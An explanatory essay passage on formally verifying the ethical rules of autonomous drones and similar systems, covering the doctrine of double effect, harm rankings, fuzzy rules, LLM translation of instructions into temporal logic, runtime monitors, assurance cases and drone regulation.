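Condition 4 counts one event as a means to another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose the agent turns on the lights and attempts an evacuation. To test whether the lights are a means to safety, it sets lights_on to false and changes nothing else. It is night, so without the lights people can't see to leave and aren't safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety, and because they have a negative score, condition 4 forbids the whole option.

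The total score is 10 − 1 = 9, which easily satisfies condition 5. But condition 4 depends only on whether each score is positive or negative, so it would forbid the rescue even if safety scored a million points and the electricity use scored minus a thousandth of a point.

Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4 alone, but the simplified example they print also breaks condition 2, because the lights being on is an intended consequence with a negative score. It breaks condition 3 too, unless people leaving the house has a positive score that the example omits. The other three options don't meet condition 5 at night because none has a positive total. The printed conditions therefore forbid every option the house has, including doing nothing.

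Stakeholders might have approved this model because lights do use electricity and people do need to see their way out. The ban on harmful means also sounds sensible, since it forbids pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley to stop the trolley. A reviewer would have to follow the chain from the lights to the rescue and notice the minus sign at the start to find the problem. Dennis and Fisher missed it themselves because they hadn't fully understood the conditions. They use the case to argue for verifying a system even after stakeholders have approved its values.

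*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) includes the same ban as Juno. Its own formal version of double effect requires that "the bad effects are not used as a means to obtain the good effects".

The researchers who built Juno could not agree on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of turning the lights on. The lights being on would score 0, and a new fact, power_used, would score −1. Even if the lights used no power, people could still see, so power_used would be a side effect and condition 4 would no longer forbid the rescue.

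This gives the right answer for the house, but the same step could allow real harm. Suppose the blood drone dives at people to scare them out of a field so it can land. If "people frightened" has a negative score, the fright is a harmful means to a safe landing, so the principle forbids the dive. If an engineer instead gives the fright a score of 0 and adds a separate fact, "people distressed", with the negative score, the distress becomes a side effect. The principle may then permit the dive, even though the people in the field experience the same thing.

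### Checking the mechanism and checking the answers

Dennis and Fisher describe checks of both the reasoning mechanism and its answers in chosen scenarios. The house could pass every check of the mechanism, because it applied double effect as written, but it would fail a check that it always evacuates when there is a fire. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that property for every combination of background facts, including day and night.

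Tests run only in daylight would miss the fault, because people can see by day and the rescue doesn't depend on the lights.

People can judge scenarios without reading any logic. A hospital manager may not understand condition 4 but can say whether a house should evacuate during a fire. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) suggests stating ethical requirements as sets of example scenarios, as formal or legal rules, or as a statistical range of acceptable behaviour across a large set of test cases.

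Scenario checks can also continue after a system enters service. Dennis and Fisher imagine a system that learns its users' values and stores them as explicit rankings. It could recheck a standard set of scenarios after each change and warn if the users' preferences gave an unusual answer. If a drone gradually learned from its operator's choices to protect its own airframe ahead of animals, such a check could flag the change before the next emergency.

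### When people disagree about the answer

Checking a scenario requires an expected answer, but people disagree about the right answer to many ethical dilemmas. Charisi and colleagues object that choosing one set of principles for a machine settles long-standing philosophical disputes ad hoc. They also warn that a machine built on its makers' ethics can end up in regions where people hold different views.

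This objection is strong for a drone about to crash into either a full stadium or a light aircraft. There may be no answer that everybody accepts, but the drone will come down somewhere, so whoever writes its rules has to take a side. The objection is much weaker for a drone that can reach an empty field. People who disagree about the stadium can still agree that the drone should choose the field, and a model checker can test whether it always does. Agreement on easy cases is useful because programs get those wrong too, as the smart home did.

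Even easy cases can depend on local views. A drone's policy might treat a cemetery as an empty field because nobody is there to be hurt. Some communities would accept an emergency landing among the graves, while others would rather the drone dented a car. Designers who consult only people from their own town won't discover this difference.

Governments could settle some of these disputes, but their rules need interpretation too. Charisi and colleagues describe a German plan for an ethical policy for cars under which "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury". This presumably means that a car should damage property rather than injure anyone. An engineer who took "precedence" to mean importance would rank property above people, making the car as dangerous as a drone with ETHAN's reversed ranks.

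### Situations that the ranking doesn't cover

A fixed ranking can also fail in a situation that its designers didn't foresee. Suppose an earthquake leaves one usable road into a town, and ambulances drive along it every few minutes. The blood drone's battery runs low while the road is empty. Its policy treats harm to animals as worse than damage to property, so the drone follows the policy by landing on the road instead of in a field of sheep, and it blocks the ambulances that come next.

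Designers could add an exception, using Juno's context rules or a higher-priority defeasible rule. However, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, object that logics that handle conflicts through exceptions require someone to model every exception. They similarly object that Mermet and Simon's ranked rules assume that every situation has a norm.

A better reply is to restrict where the drone operates. Charisi and colleagues consider explicit rules best suited to limited domains whose contexts designers can predict. That includes a daily delivery route over mapped farmland but not disaster relief. The drone could also ask a human operator for help in unfamiliar situations, but it would first have to recognise them. In the earthquake, it detects an empty road, so nothing prompts it to ask. Bonnemains and colleagues exclude the similar problem of recognising an ethical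 dilemma from their study.

### What counts as harm

Before ranking harms, someone has to decide which facts are harms. Bonnemains and colleagues use an invented military dilemma to show how much depends on this decision. A drone is flying to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can continue and destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

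They modelled three ethical frameworks and applied each to both decisions:

| Framework | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological (based on the nature of the decision) | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on the method of comparison |

Under the doctrine of double effect, the drone may not sacrifice itself to save the civilians. The model lists "drone destroyed" as a negative fact, and the drone's destruction is what keeps the civilians safe, so the drone would be using a harm as the means to a good result. Bonnemains and colleagues find this troubling and ask whether we should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk.

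If we remove "drone destroyed" from the list of harms, on the grounds that a drone is replaceable equipment, blocking the missile becomes acceptable even though the situation hasn't changed. The remaining negative facts are that the launcher survives and that the factory is under threat. Neither is a means to saving the civilians, and both are already proportionate to that benefit in the model.

Double effect requires the harm to be proportionate to the benefit, and the verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how the model compares a set of harms with a set of benefits. One criterion requires each harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harming the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, so the decision passes. The other criterion requires each benefit to have at least one harm that is proportionate to it. One benefit is that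 the drone stays intact, and harming civilians isn't proportionate to that, so the decision fails. Under this criterion, adding a trivial benefit can make an acceptable decision unacceptable, which few people would expect from the word "proportionate".

Machine learning still requires these choices. Charisi and colleagues note that designers must configure a learning system to use some features of its data and ignore others. For instance, configuring it to consider an action's consequences instead of the agent's motives largely determines its moral theory.

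Bonnemains and colleagues defend formal models by arguing that they show where the subjective judgements are. This is an advantage because a reader who disagrees about the drone can point to "drone destroyed" in the list of harms and ask the designers to justify it. But the reader can only challenge judgements that appear in the model. For example, the model doesn't list noise over the civilians' homes as a fact, so the reader can't dispute how it was labelled.

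### Whether ethics can be written as rules

Bonnemains and colleagues describe ethics as mostly a process of thought, in which people consider each case to find the fairest decision. If that is right, no list of rules will be complete, however carefully people choose the harms it covers.

Suppose the blood drone's route crosses a burial service. The drone is flying at a legal height, it endangers nobody, and its delivery isn't urgent. A considerate pilot would go around, but the drone flies straight over the mourners. It breaks none of its rules, because nobody thought to write one about funerals. A funeral rule would help next time, but not at a wedding or a minute's silence. A general rule such as "be considerate" would cover all three, but an engineer could not turn it into a formula without first deciding what it requires in each case.

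This is a good reason not to call a verified drone "ethical" without qualification, but not a reason to leave out rules altogether. The drone will follow some program whether or not ethics reduces to rules, and people don't need a complete theory of ethics to reasonably demand that it never land on someone when an empty field is in range. Dennis and Fisher similarly acknowledge that it may be impossible to formalise the requirement that a system always choose the most ethical action, and look for narrower properties to check.

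Charisi and colleagues describe another option, an "ethical Turing test", in which a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. This doesn't require anyone to write down the ethicist's reasons, but it tests only the dilemmas that somebody included, so a drone could pass without being tested on one that involves a funeral.

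### Translating instructions with a language model

Most drone operators can't write temporal logic, and software that translates their instructions could remove one source of error. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to turn English instructions into signal temporal logic (STL). They used 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas from an existing dataset, and explanations of the intermediate steps written by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward well-formed formulas that resembled the reference answers.

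After the researchers standardised the notation, the model's formula exactly matched the reference for 98.0 per cent of 4,000 new sentences. The same model scored 45.2 per cent without special training, and 93.3 per cent when trained without the explanations or reinforcement learning. Explanations and reinforcement learning together therefore added 4.7 percentage points, although the paper's text says 5.8.

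This is a strong result, but about 80 of the 4,000 formulas are still wrong. The result also measures agreement with the dataset, so if a reference formula misrepresents its sentence, repeating the mistake counts as correct.

The drone examples show how a well-formed formula can miss part of an instruction. In one, the drone must reach a goal and, "along the way", visit one of two intermediate targets. Leaving out the obstacles, the translation is:

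(F[0,T] target1 ∨ F[0,T] target2) ∧ F[0,T] goal

The formula allows the drone to fly to the goal first and visit a target afterwards. Adding ¬goal U[0,T] (target1 ∨ target2) would capture "along the way" by keeping the drone out of the goal until it has visited a target. The planner happened to produce a flight that visited a target first, so the simulation didn't reveal this problem.

In an outdoor test, a drone had to "search" three rescue areas within 60 seconds while avoiding no-fly zones. In the logical formula for this task, "search" means entering each area at least once. The drone completed its flight and found a victim in one of the areas, but it would also have satisfied the formula by crossing a corner of each area without detecting anyone.

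The system can also repair a formula, but only when no flight can satisfy it. The planner identifies a small set of conflicting requirements, and the language model selects either a time limit or a condition, such as the size of the goal area, to relax. An optimiser then calculates how far to relax it. The system never relaxes the rules on obstacles and no-fly zones. In the published example, a drone has 20 seconds to reach a goal behind an obstacle. It can't fly around the obstacle in time, so the system extends the deadline to 30 seconds.

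This kind of repair is useful for finding impossible instructions, but it doesn't detect incorrect translations. Both the "along the way" formula and the "search" formula went to the planner unrepaired because a flight could satisfy them. A repair can also make a correct formula wrong. If blood must reach a patient within 20 minutes, extending the deadline to 30 could produce a feasible flight that arrives too late to help. The system sends the repaired formula directly back to the planner, and Ping and colleagues describe no step in which the operator approves the change. Showing the operator the new deadline and a flight that only just satisfies the formula would let them object.

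### Checking fuzzy rules against an expert

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, by Abeer Dyoub and Francesca Lisi, addresses the problem that many ethical terms have no sharp boundary. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. "The park is crowded" might be true to degree 0.7, which measures how well "crowded" describes the park, not the probability that it is crowded.

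The example is a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition, and uses these ratings to estimate the risk of physical harm. If the risk is low, the robot accepts her refusal; if medium, it tries again later; if high, it tries again immediately. Each rule also has a certainty between 0 and 1.

Dyoub and Lisi translate the rules into a Petri net and check it for four structural errors: missing connections, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules. They found none in the robot's 12 rules. Because the check covers only the structure of the rules, it would also find no errors if somebody swapped the actions for low and high risk, so that the robot accepted a patient's refusal only when the refusal put the patient in danger.

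Dyoub and Lisi then compared the rules with a "validation referent", a separate model that domain experts are supposed to supply. The comparison showed that the robot's rules mistakenly ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, so the researchers added this information and a rule that uses it.

They next tested two cases with expected results. In one, the patient's severity was "high" to degree 0.9 and her mental condition "bad" to degree 0.8. The method multiplies the smaller degree by the rule's certainty, 0.9, so her risk is "high" to degree 0.72. The expert required more than 0.7, so the rules passed. In the other case, the robot should have concluded "try again later" to a degree above 0.7 but reached only 0.64. (The method also calls for multiplying by the last rule's certainty, which would give 0.51.) The robot reached the right conclusion, but to too low a degree,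 so the fault may lie in the certainties or in the expert's threshold.

A drone team could use the same method for rules about crowds, wind and battery charge. The comparison can detect a wrong rule only where the rule disagrees with the referent. Dyoub and Lisi suggest basing referents on the views of ordinary people, expert opinion or legal standards, and leave the details to future work. Whoever supplies the referent should work independently of the people who wrote the rules. If the same experts write both and none of them considers that ambulances might use an empty road, the two models will agree and the drone will still block the ambulances.

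## What a proof establishes about a drone in flight

Suppose the blood drone's rules match what people meant by them, and a model checker has proved that its program obeys them. The proof is about the runs of a model. It extends to a real flight only through a conditional:

A proved property holds in flight if the model covers the drone and its surroundings, the code behaves as the model does, the verification tools are sound, and the controllers carry out the actions the program selects.

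| Premise | A failure that breaks it | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model covers the drone and its surroundings | A damaged propeller doubles the power the drone needs | Hazard analysis, incident records, flight logs |
| The code behaves as the model does | A software update changes a plan after the check | Checking the program itself, or generating it from the model |
| The tools are sound | A bug makes the model checker skip some states | Planted errors, a second checker, proofs that another program can check |
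| The controllers carry out the choice | A gust pushes the drone out of the field it chose | Hybrid-system analysis, simulation, flight tests |

If a premise is false, the proof no longer gives a reason to think the drone is safe, though it may still be safe. If engineers are 99 per cent confident in each of the four premises, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4 per cent, so the argument supports the property with only 96 per cent confidence, however rigorous the proof. Checking more formulas doesn't raise that figure unless it makes one of the premises more likely.

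### What the model leaves out

A human pilot notices at once if a wing comes off, so no rule requires pilots to keep checking that they have two. Fisher and colleagues use this example to show how much regulations leave unstated. A program would have to be designed to treat a missing wing as a fault and avoid manoeuvres that require both wings. In another of their examples, an engine explosion set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, and the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. A program with no concept of an exploded engine might not have managed this.

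The blood drone could fail in a less dramatic way. Suppose it has 10 per cent of its charge left, and reaching the field normally takes 6 per cent. The program selects the field, which is the correct decision according to the model. But a chipped propeller has doubled the drone's power use, so the trip takes 12 per cent and the drone comes down short.

Which inaccuracies in a model are dangerous depends on the rule. For a rule about what must always hold, such as AG ¬person_risk, extra runs that the real drone could never follow can at worst cause a false alarm, but missing runs can hide a violation. For a rule about what remains possible, such as AG EF landed, extra runs can make the rule appear to hold when it doesn't. The six-state model satisfies this rule because s1 links to three landing sites. If the damaged drone can't reach any of them, it doesn't satisfy the rule even though the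 model does.

Engineers can also build a model from logs of real flights, a technique called process mining. Fisher and colleagues warn that such a model covers only the situations in the logs, so a proof about it establishes nothing about other flights. Logs are more useful for finding gaps in a model that engineers wrote themselves, because a single logged flight that matches no run of the model shows that the model is incomplete.

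### From the model to the code

How far the model can differ from the code depends on what the checker examines. Agent JPF runs the agent program itself, but somebody has to write a Spin model by hand and may make mistakes or simplify the system. Humphrey and Muñoz, for example, simplified ICAROUS by modelling its parallel modules as a single process.

Fisher and colleagues note that many modern model checkers and theorem provers can generate software from a verified model, so engineers don't have to translate the model into code by hand. The compiler, operating system and processor can still introduce faults. The proof also applies only to the version that was checked, so the team has to repeat the check for each release, even if the only change is a shorter landing routine.

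Faults in the checker are hard to notice when the answer is "true". An engineer can replay a counterexample step by step and see whether it breaks the rule, but a "true" result comes with no run to inspect. A checker that skipped half the states could also report "true". Planting an error, as Webster and colleagues did, gives some protection. Some theorem provers also produce a complete proof that a much smaller program can check.

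### A gust over the right field

Suppose the decision layer correctly chooses the empty field. The landing point is 12 metres from the field's eastern edge, where a footpath runs. The model has one state for "descending over the field", which links only to "landed in the field". Just before touchdown, a gust from the west pushes the drone sideways faster than its controllers can correct, and it comes down on the footpath.

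The proof that the program always chooses the field is still valid. The error is in the link from "descending over the field" to "landed in the field". The model treats the whole descent as one state, although a gust can carry the drone over the edge from some positions but not others.

Hybrid-system analysis combines the program's discrete choices with the aircraft's continuous motion. The program switches between modes such as "descend" and "climb", and equations describe how the drone moves in each mode. The analysis then calculates the reachable set, which contains every position the drone could reach. In a crude version, let x be the drone's distance east of the landing point in metres. Assume that a gust makes it drift at up to 3 metres per second and that the controllers stop the drift within 5 seconds. If the drone starts at x = 0:

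−3 ≤ dx/dt ≤ 3 for at most 5 seconds, so −15 ≤ x ≤ 15.

The footpath starts at x = 12, which is inside the reachable set, so the model needs another link, from "descending over the field" to "landed on the footpath". To prevent that landing, the designers could require a landing point more than 15 metres from any edge, or forbid the current one when the drift could reach 12/5 = 2.4 metres per second.

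For a realistic aircraft, the exact reachable set is usually too hard to compute, so the tools calculate a larger set that contains it. If the larger set stays inside the field, the drone does too. If the larger set crosses the edge, engineers need a more precise calculation to find out whether the drone could actually leave the field. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle for inspecting pipes and cables. Its developers use reachability analysis during operation to allow for uncertainty about the environment.

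All of this depends on the figures of 3 metres per second and 5 seconds. A simulator with a detailed aircraft model and recorded winds can test them and estimate how often the drone would miss the field. If it landed on the footpath in 4 of 10,000 simulated descents, engineers could check when gusts struck in those 4 and redesign that part of the descent. The estimate would apply only to winds like the recorded ones. Webster and colleagues made a similar comparison with a simulator and found that their model treated turns as instant.

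Flight tests can reveal effects that both the equations and the simulator leave out. For example, the box of blood might catch the wind and increase the drift to 3.6 metres per second. One such flight would refute the original assumption and extend the reachable set to 18 metres on either side. A flight that stays within the limit is much weaker evidence, because the next gust may be stronger.

### Monitors and fallbacks

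Engineers can't test every wind in advance, but the drone can check during the flight whether their assumptions still hold. A runtime monitor reads the drone's sensor data, messages and commands, compares them with a specification, and can trigger a fallback. In *Rule-Based Verification of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024), Sieber, Vieira da Silva and colleagues point out that a monitor analyses only the current flight and so doesn't depend on the accuracy of a model.

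For the landing, one monitor could check the assumption about drift and react as soon as the drone moves sideways at more than 3 metres per second, even in the middle of the field. Another could track the distance to the edge. Suppose the fallback is to climb to 30 metres, where the drone can drift over the footpath without landing on anyone, and then try again. If the drone needs one second to start climbing, it can drift 3 metres in that time. Its measured position may also be wrong by 2 metres, so the second monitor has to trigger the climb when the measured distance to the edge falls to 5 metres.

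Now suppose the climb and second descent would use 4 per cent of the battery, and only 3 per cent is left. The monitor correctly detects that the drone is too close to the edge, but if the drone climbs, it will run out of power and fall. It can only continue its descent, sound a warning and steer for the least harmful spot it can still reach. The monitor should have tested the battery before the descent began, and allowed the landing only if there was enough charge for a second attempt. In general, a monitor has to act while the fallback still works.

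Developers also need evidence that the fallback is safe. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS and a drone may lose its signal. If that happens, the drone retraces its path and lands. The hazards include flying too close to surfaces, hitting equipment and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. The developers therefore examined the return flight with a hazard analysis, laboratory experiments and a simulator that models mines and the people in them.

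A monitor can't detect a violation of a liveness property such as "the drone eventually lands" unless someone adds a deadline. And if the decision layer misses a person in long grass, a monitor that uses the same camera will miss them too.

Too many fallbacks are also a problem, since a blood drone that never leaves the hospital would satisfy every rule about landing. Fisher and colleagues give the similar example of an automated air traffic controller that prevents conflicts by grounding all aircraft. They want regulators to specify a minimum level of service alongside the safety rules, such as a maximum wait for clearance to fly.

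### Drone monitors since 2024

Sieber and colleagues designed their monitor for an operator who is responsible for a drone but doesn't fly it. Commercial software can already keep a drone out of a geographical zone, but they note that it can't determine whether entry is prohibited in a given situation. Their monitor stores facts about the drone, its surroundings and the law in an ontology, a structured database from which software can derive new facts. Safety rules have an if-then form, and the monitor reports unsafe behaviour when all the conditions of a rule are true. The operator can then see which rule and facts led to the report.

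The database uses the open-world assumption, so a missing fact counts as unknown instead of false. If the database doesn't mention people in the field, the monitor doesn't infer that the field is empty. The monitor can establish that a flight is unsafe but never that it is safe, because a relevant fact or rule may be missing. Sieber and colleagues present the method as a supplement to a full risk assessment.

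Yan, Yang and colleagues built a monitor for other people's drones, such as one that flies towards a hospital's helipad without permission (*Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs*, 2026). What the drone's pilot or program will do next is unknown, so the monitor uses six models of motion at once: constant velocity, constant acceleration and four rates of turn. Ten times a second, it compares their predictions with the available sensor readings and gives more weight to the models that fit. It then predicts the drone's position over the next second, along with a region that should contain the drone with 95 per cent probability. The monitor enlarges each no-fly zone by the size of this region, so greater uncertainty produces an earlier warning.

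The rule is an STL formula that requires the drone to stay out of the zones. Its robustness, ρ, is the distance to the enlarged zone, and the monitor converts it into a risk score:

R = max(0, 1 − ρ/0.2)

A score of 0.5 triggers an "advisory" warning, 0.7 an "alert" and 0.9 a "critical" warning. If ρ is 0.05, the score is 0.75 and the monitor issues an alert. This score means that a quarter of the chosen safety margin is left, not that the drone has a 75 per cent chance of entering the zone.

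Yan and colleagues tested the monitor indoors on a drone that flew a delivery route past four no-fly zones. Motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's true position, and the researchers used this record to simulate three sensors. The warning level rose as the drone approached the zones, and the predicted margin sometimes shrank while the current margin was still ample. In 1,000 simulated runs, the median position error was 0.026, on a course where the zones extend 0.2 or 0.3 from their centres. The monitor was more accurate than each of six filters that used a single model of motion.

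This shows that several models of motion work better than one, which isn't surprising. The design is new in that the STL score also influences how the monitor switches between models. To test this, Yan and colleagues needed to compare their monitor with one that uses the same six models but ignores the score. They explain how to create that version by setting some parameters to zero, but they don't report its results. They also don't report how many intrusions the monitor missed, how many false alarms it raised, or how much warning it gave on average. A one-second prediction would also be short outdoors for a drone flying at 15 metres per second.

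In the space-debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced into a robotic arm's system. This is a fair test of whether a monitor works, but it covers only faults that somebody had already thought of.

### Proof inside an assurance case

Developers can write an assurance case to help someone decide whether all this evidence is enough to let the drone fly. The case argues step by step that the drone is fit for a particular job. It starts with a claim, such as "the blood drone is acceptably safe on its daily route over farmland", and divides it into smaller claims until each has supporting evidence. The model checker's result would support the claim that the program selects the empty field when one is in range. Wind data and flight tests would support the claim that the drone lands where the program directs it. A reviewer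 who doubts the wind data can then see which conclusions depend on it.

Aviation already has a way to use proofs as evidence. Fisher and colleagues describe compliance with the DO-178C standard as the primary way to get civil aircraft software approved. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, adapts the standard's objectives for developers who use formal methods. A developer could therefore use a proof as part of the evidence that a decision layer meets its requirements. But DO-333 is about producing software, so the requirement that a drone choose a road over a crowded park would have to come from somewhere else.

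Fisher and colleagues propose basing such requirements on how authorities license people. Their framework places a layer of reactions, such as an autopilot's adjustments, below a decision layer of rules and principles. They would replace a pilot's test of physical skill with tests of the software in simulation, and the test of rules knowledge with scenarios or formal verification. To assess ethical judgement, they would verify the program's rules if it reasons about ethics explicitly, and otherwise observe its behaviour in difficult scenarios. This would give an ethical proof a definite role in certification, but in 2020 the framework was still a proposal to regulators.

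They also found that existing approaches to certification often assume that developers can list every hazard in advance and that the hazards won't change during the system's life. A drone delivering blood along one mapped route might come close to meeting these assumptions, but a drone that learns during service or flies to a new disaster area each week would not. In June 2026, Farrell and colleagues still described the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

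Even a complete technical case leaves out the people around the drone. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, discuss ATRACT, a British project to develop a drone that helps medics decide which battlefield casualties to treat first. They argue that trustworthiness comes from governance, documentation and oversight "rather than code alone". Lee, Kenning and colleagues, in *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, turn this into tasks for the developers, who have to record where the training data came from, decide who is responsible for errors, let medics reject the drone's recommendations, and open the system to outside audits.

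These tasks address failures that a model checker can't find. If medics trust the drone so much that they stop examining casualties themselves, a correct proof about its software won't help a person the drone overlooks. The checklist doesn't mention formal methods, but it would benefit from them too. It requires that a badly wounded civilian come before a less seriously wounded allied soldier. Engineers could write this as a formula and check whether the software's ranking ever violates it, whereas an audit of past cases would find a violation only if one had already occurred.

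### What regulators ask for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits routine flights of small drones to the operator's line of sight, and operators have needed individual exemptions to fly farther. On 7 August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration published a proposed rule, known as Part 108, to make longer flights routine. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final version went to the government's regulatory reviewers on 10 July 2026, and the FAA has until 7 December to issue it.

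The summary on the FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) page lists requirements for operations, manufacturing, separation from other aircraft, authorisation, security and record keeping. It doesn't mention ethical decision-making or formal proof, and it is too short to settle whether the FAA would accept a proof as evidence for one of these requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) describes the proposed rule as "performance-based", which suggests that manufacturers would have some freedom in how they show that a drone meets it. Pete Meachum, the Department of Transportation's chief of staff, likewise says in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that the department wanted to avoid tying the rule to particular technologies.

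The proposal would also change what engineers have to prove. Drones would normally have right of way over crewed aircraft, with exceptions that Crowell & Moring list. A drone would have to give way if the other aircraft is broadcasting its position, if the encounter is in certain busy airspace, if the other aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or if they are over the most densely populated areas. As a formula:

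G((conflict ∧ (broadcasting ∨ busy_airspace ∨ at_airport ∨ dense_area)) → give_way)

A model checker could test this as it tested the older Rules of the Air, but any proof based on the older right-of-way rules would have to be redone. The guarantee would also depend on the drone's receiver working. If the receiver failed, the program would treat a broadcasting aircraft as a silent one and might hold its course. A report by the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft, according to AVweb.

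Sieber and colleagues report that under a 2018 European Union regulation, the remote pilot of an automated flight can still intervene, while a 2019 EU regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't. They found no more detailed legal classification. Neither definition covers how a drone should choose between harms or settles whether EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, would accept a proof about such choices. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a human in command at all times.

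### Evidence from drones in service

In their studies of drone ethics, Dennis and colleagues, Ghosh and Smith, and Abeywickrama and Ramchurn checked programs or models on a computer, and none of them reported on a drone in service. Kohaut and colleagues flew a real drone, but they tested its compliance with legal limits and did not formally prove anything about ethical choices. ATRACT was still in development when Lee and colleagues described it. Its checklist describes the system as "not fully autonomous" and leaves legal and ethical judgements to the human operator.

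A drone with formally verified ethics could already be flying, because a manufacturer or an armed force may have gone further than these studies without publishing its work. The studies also leave open whether verifying a drone's ethical choices reduces the harm it does, because none of them includes flight records.
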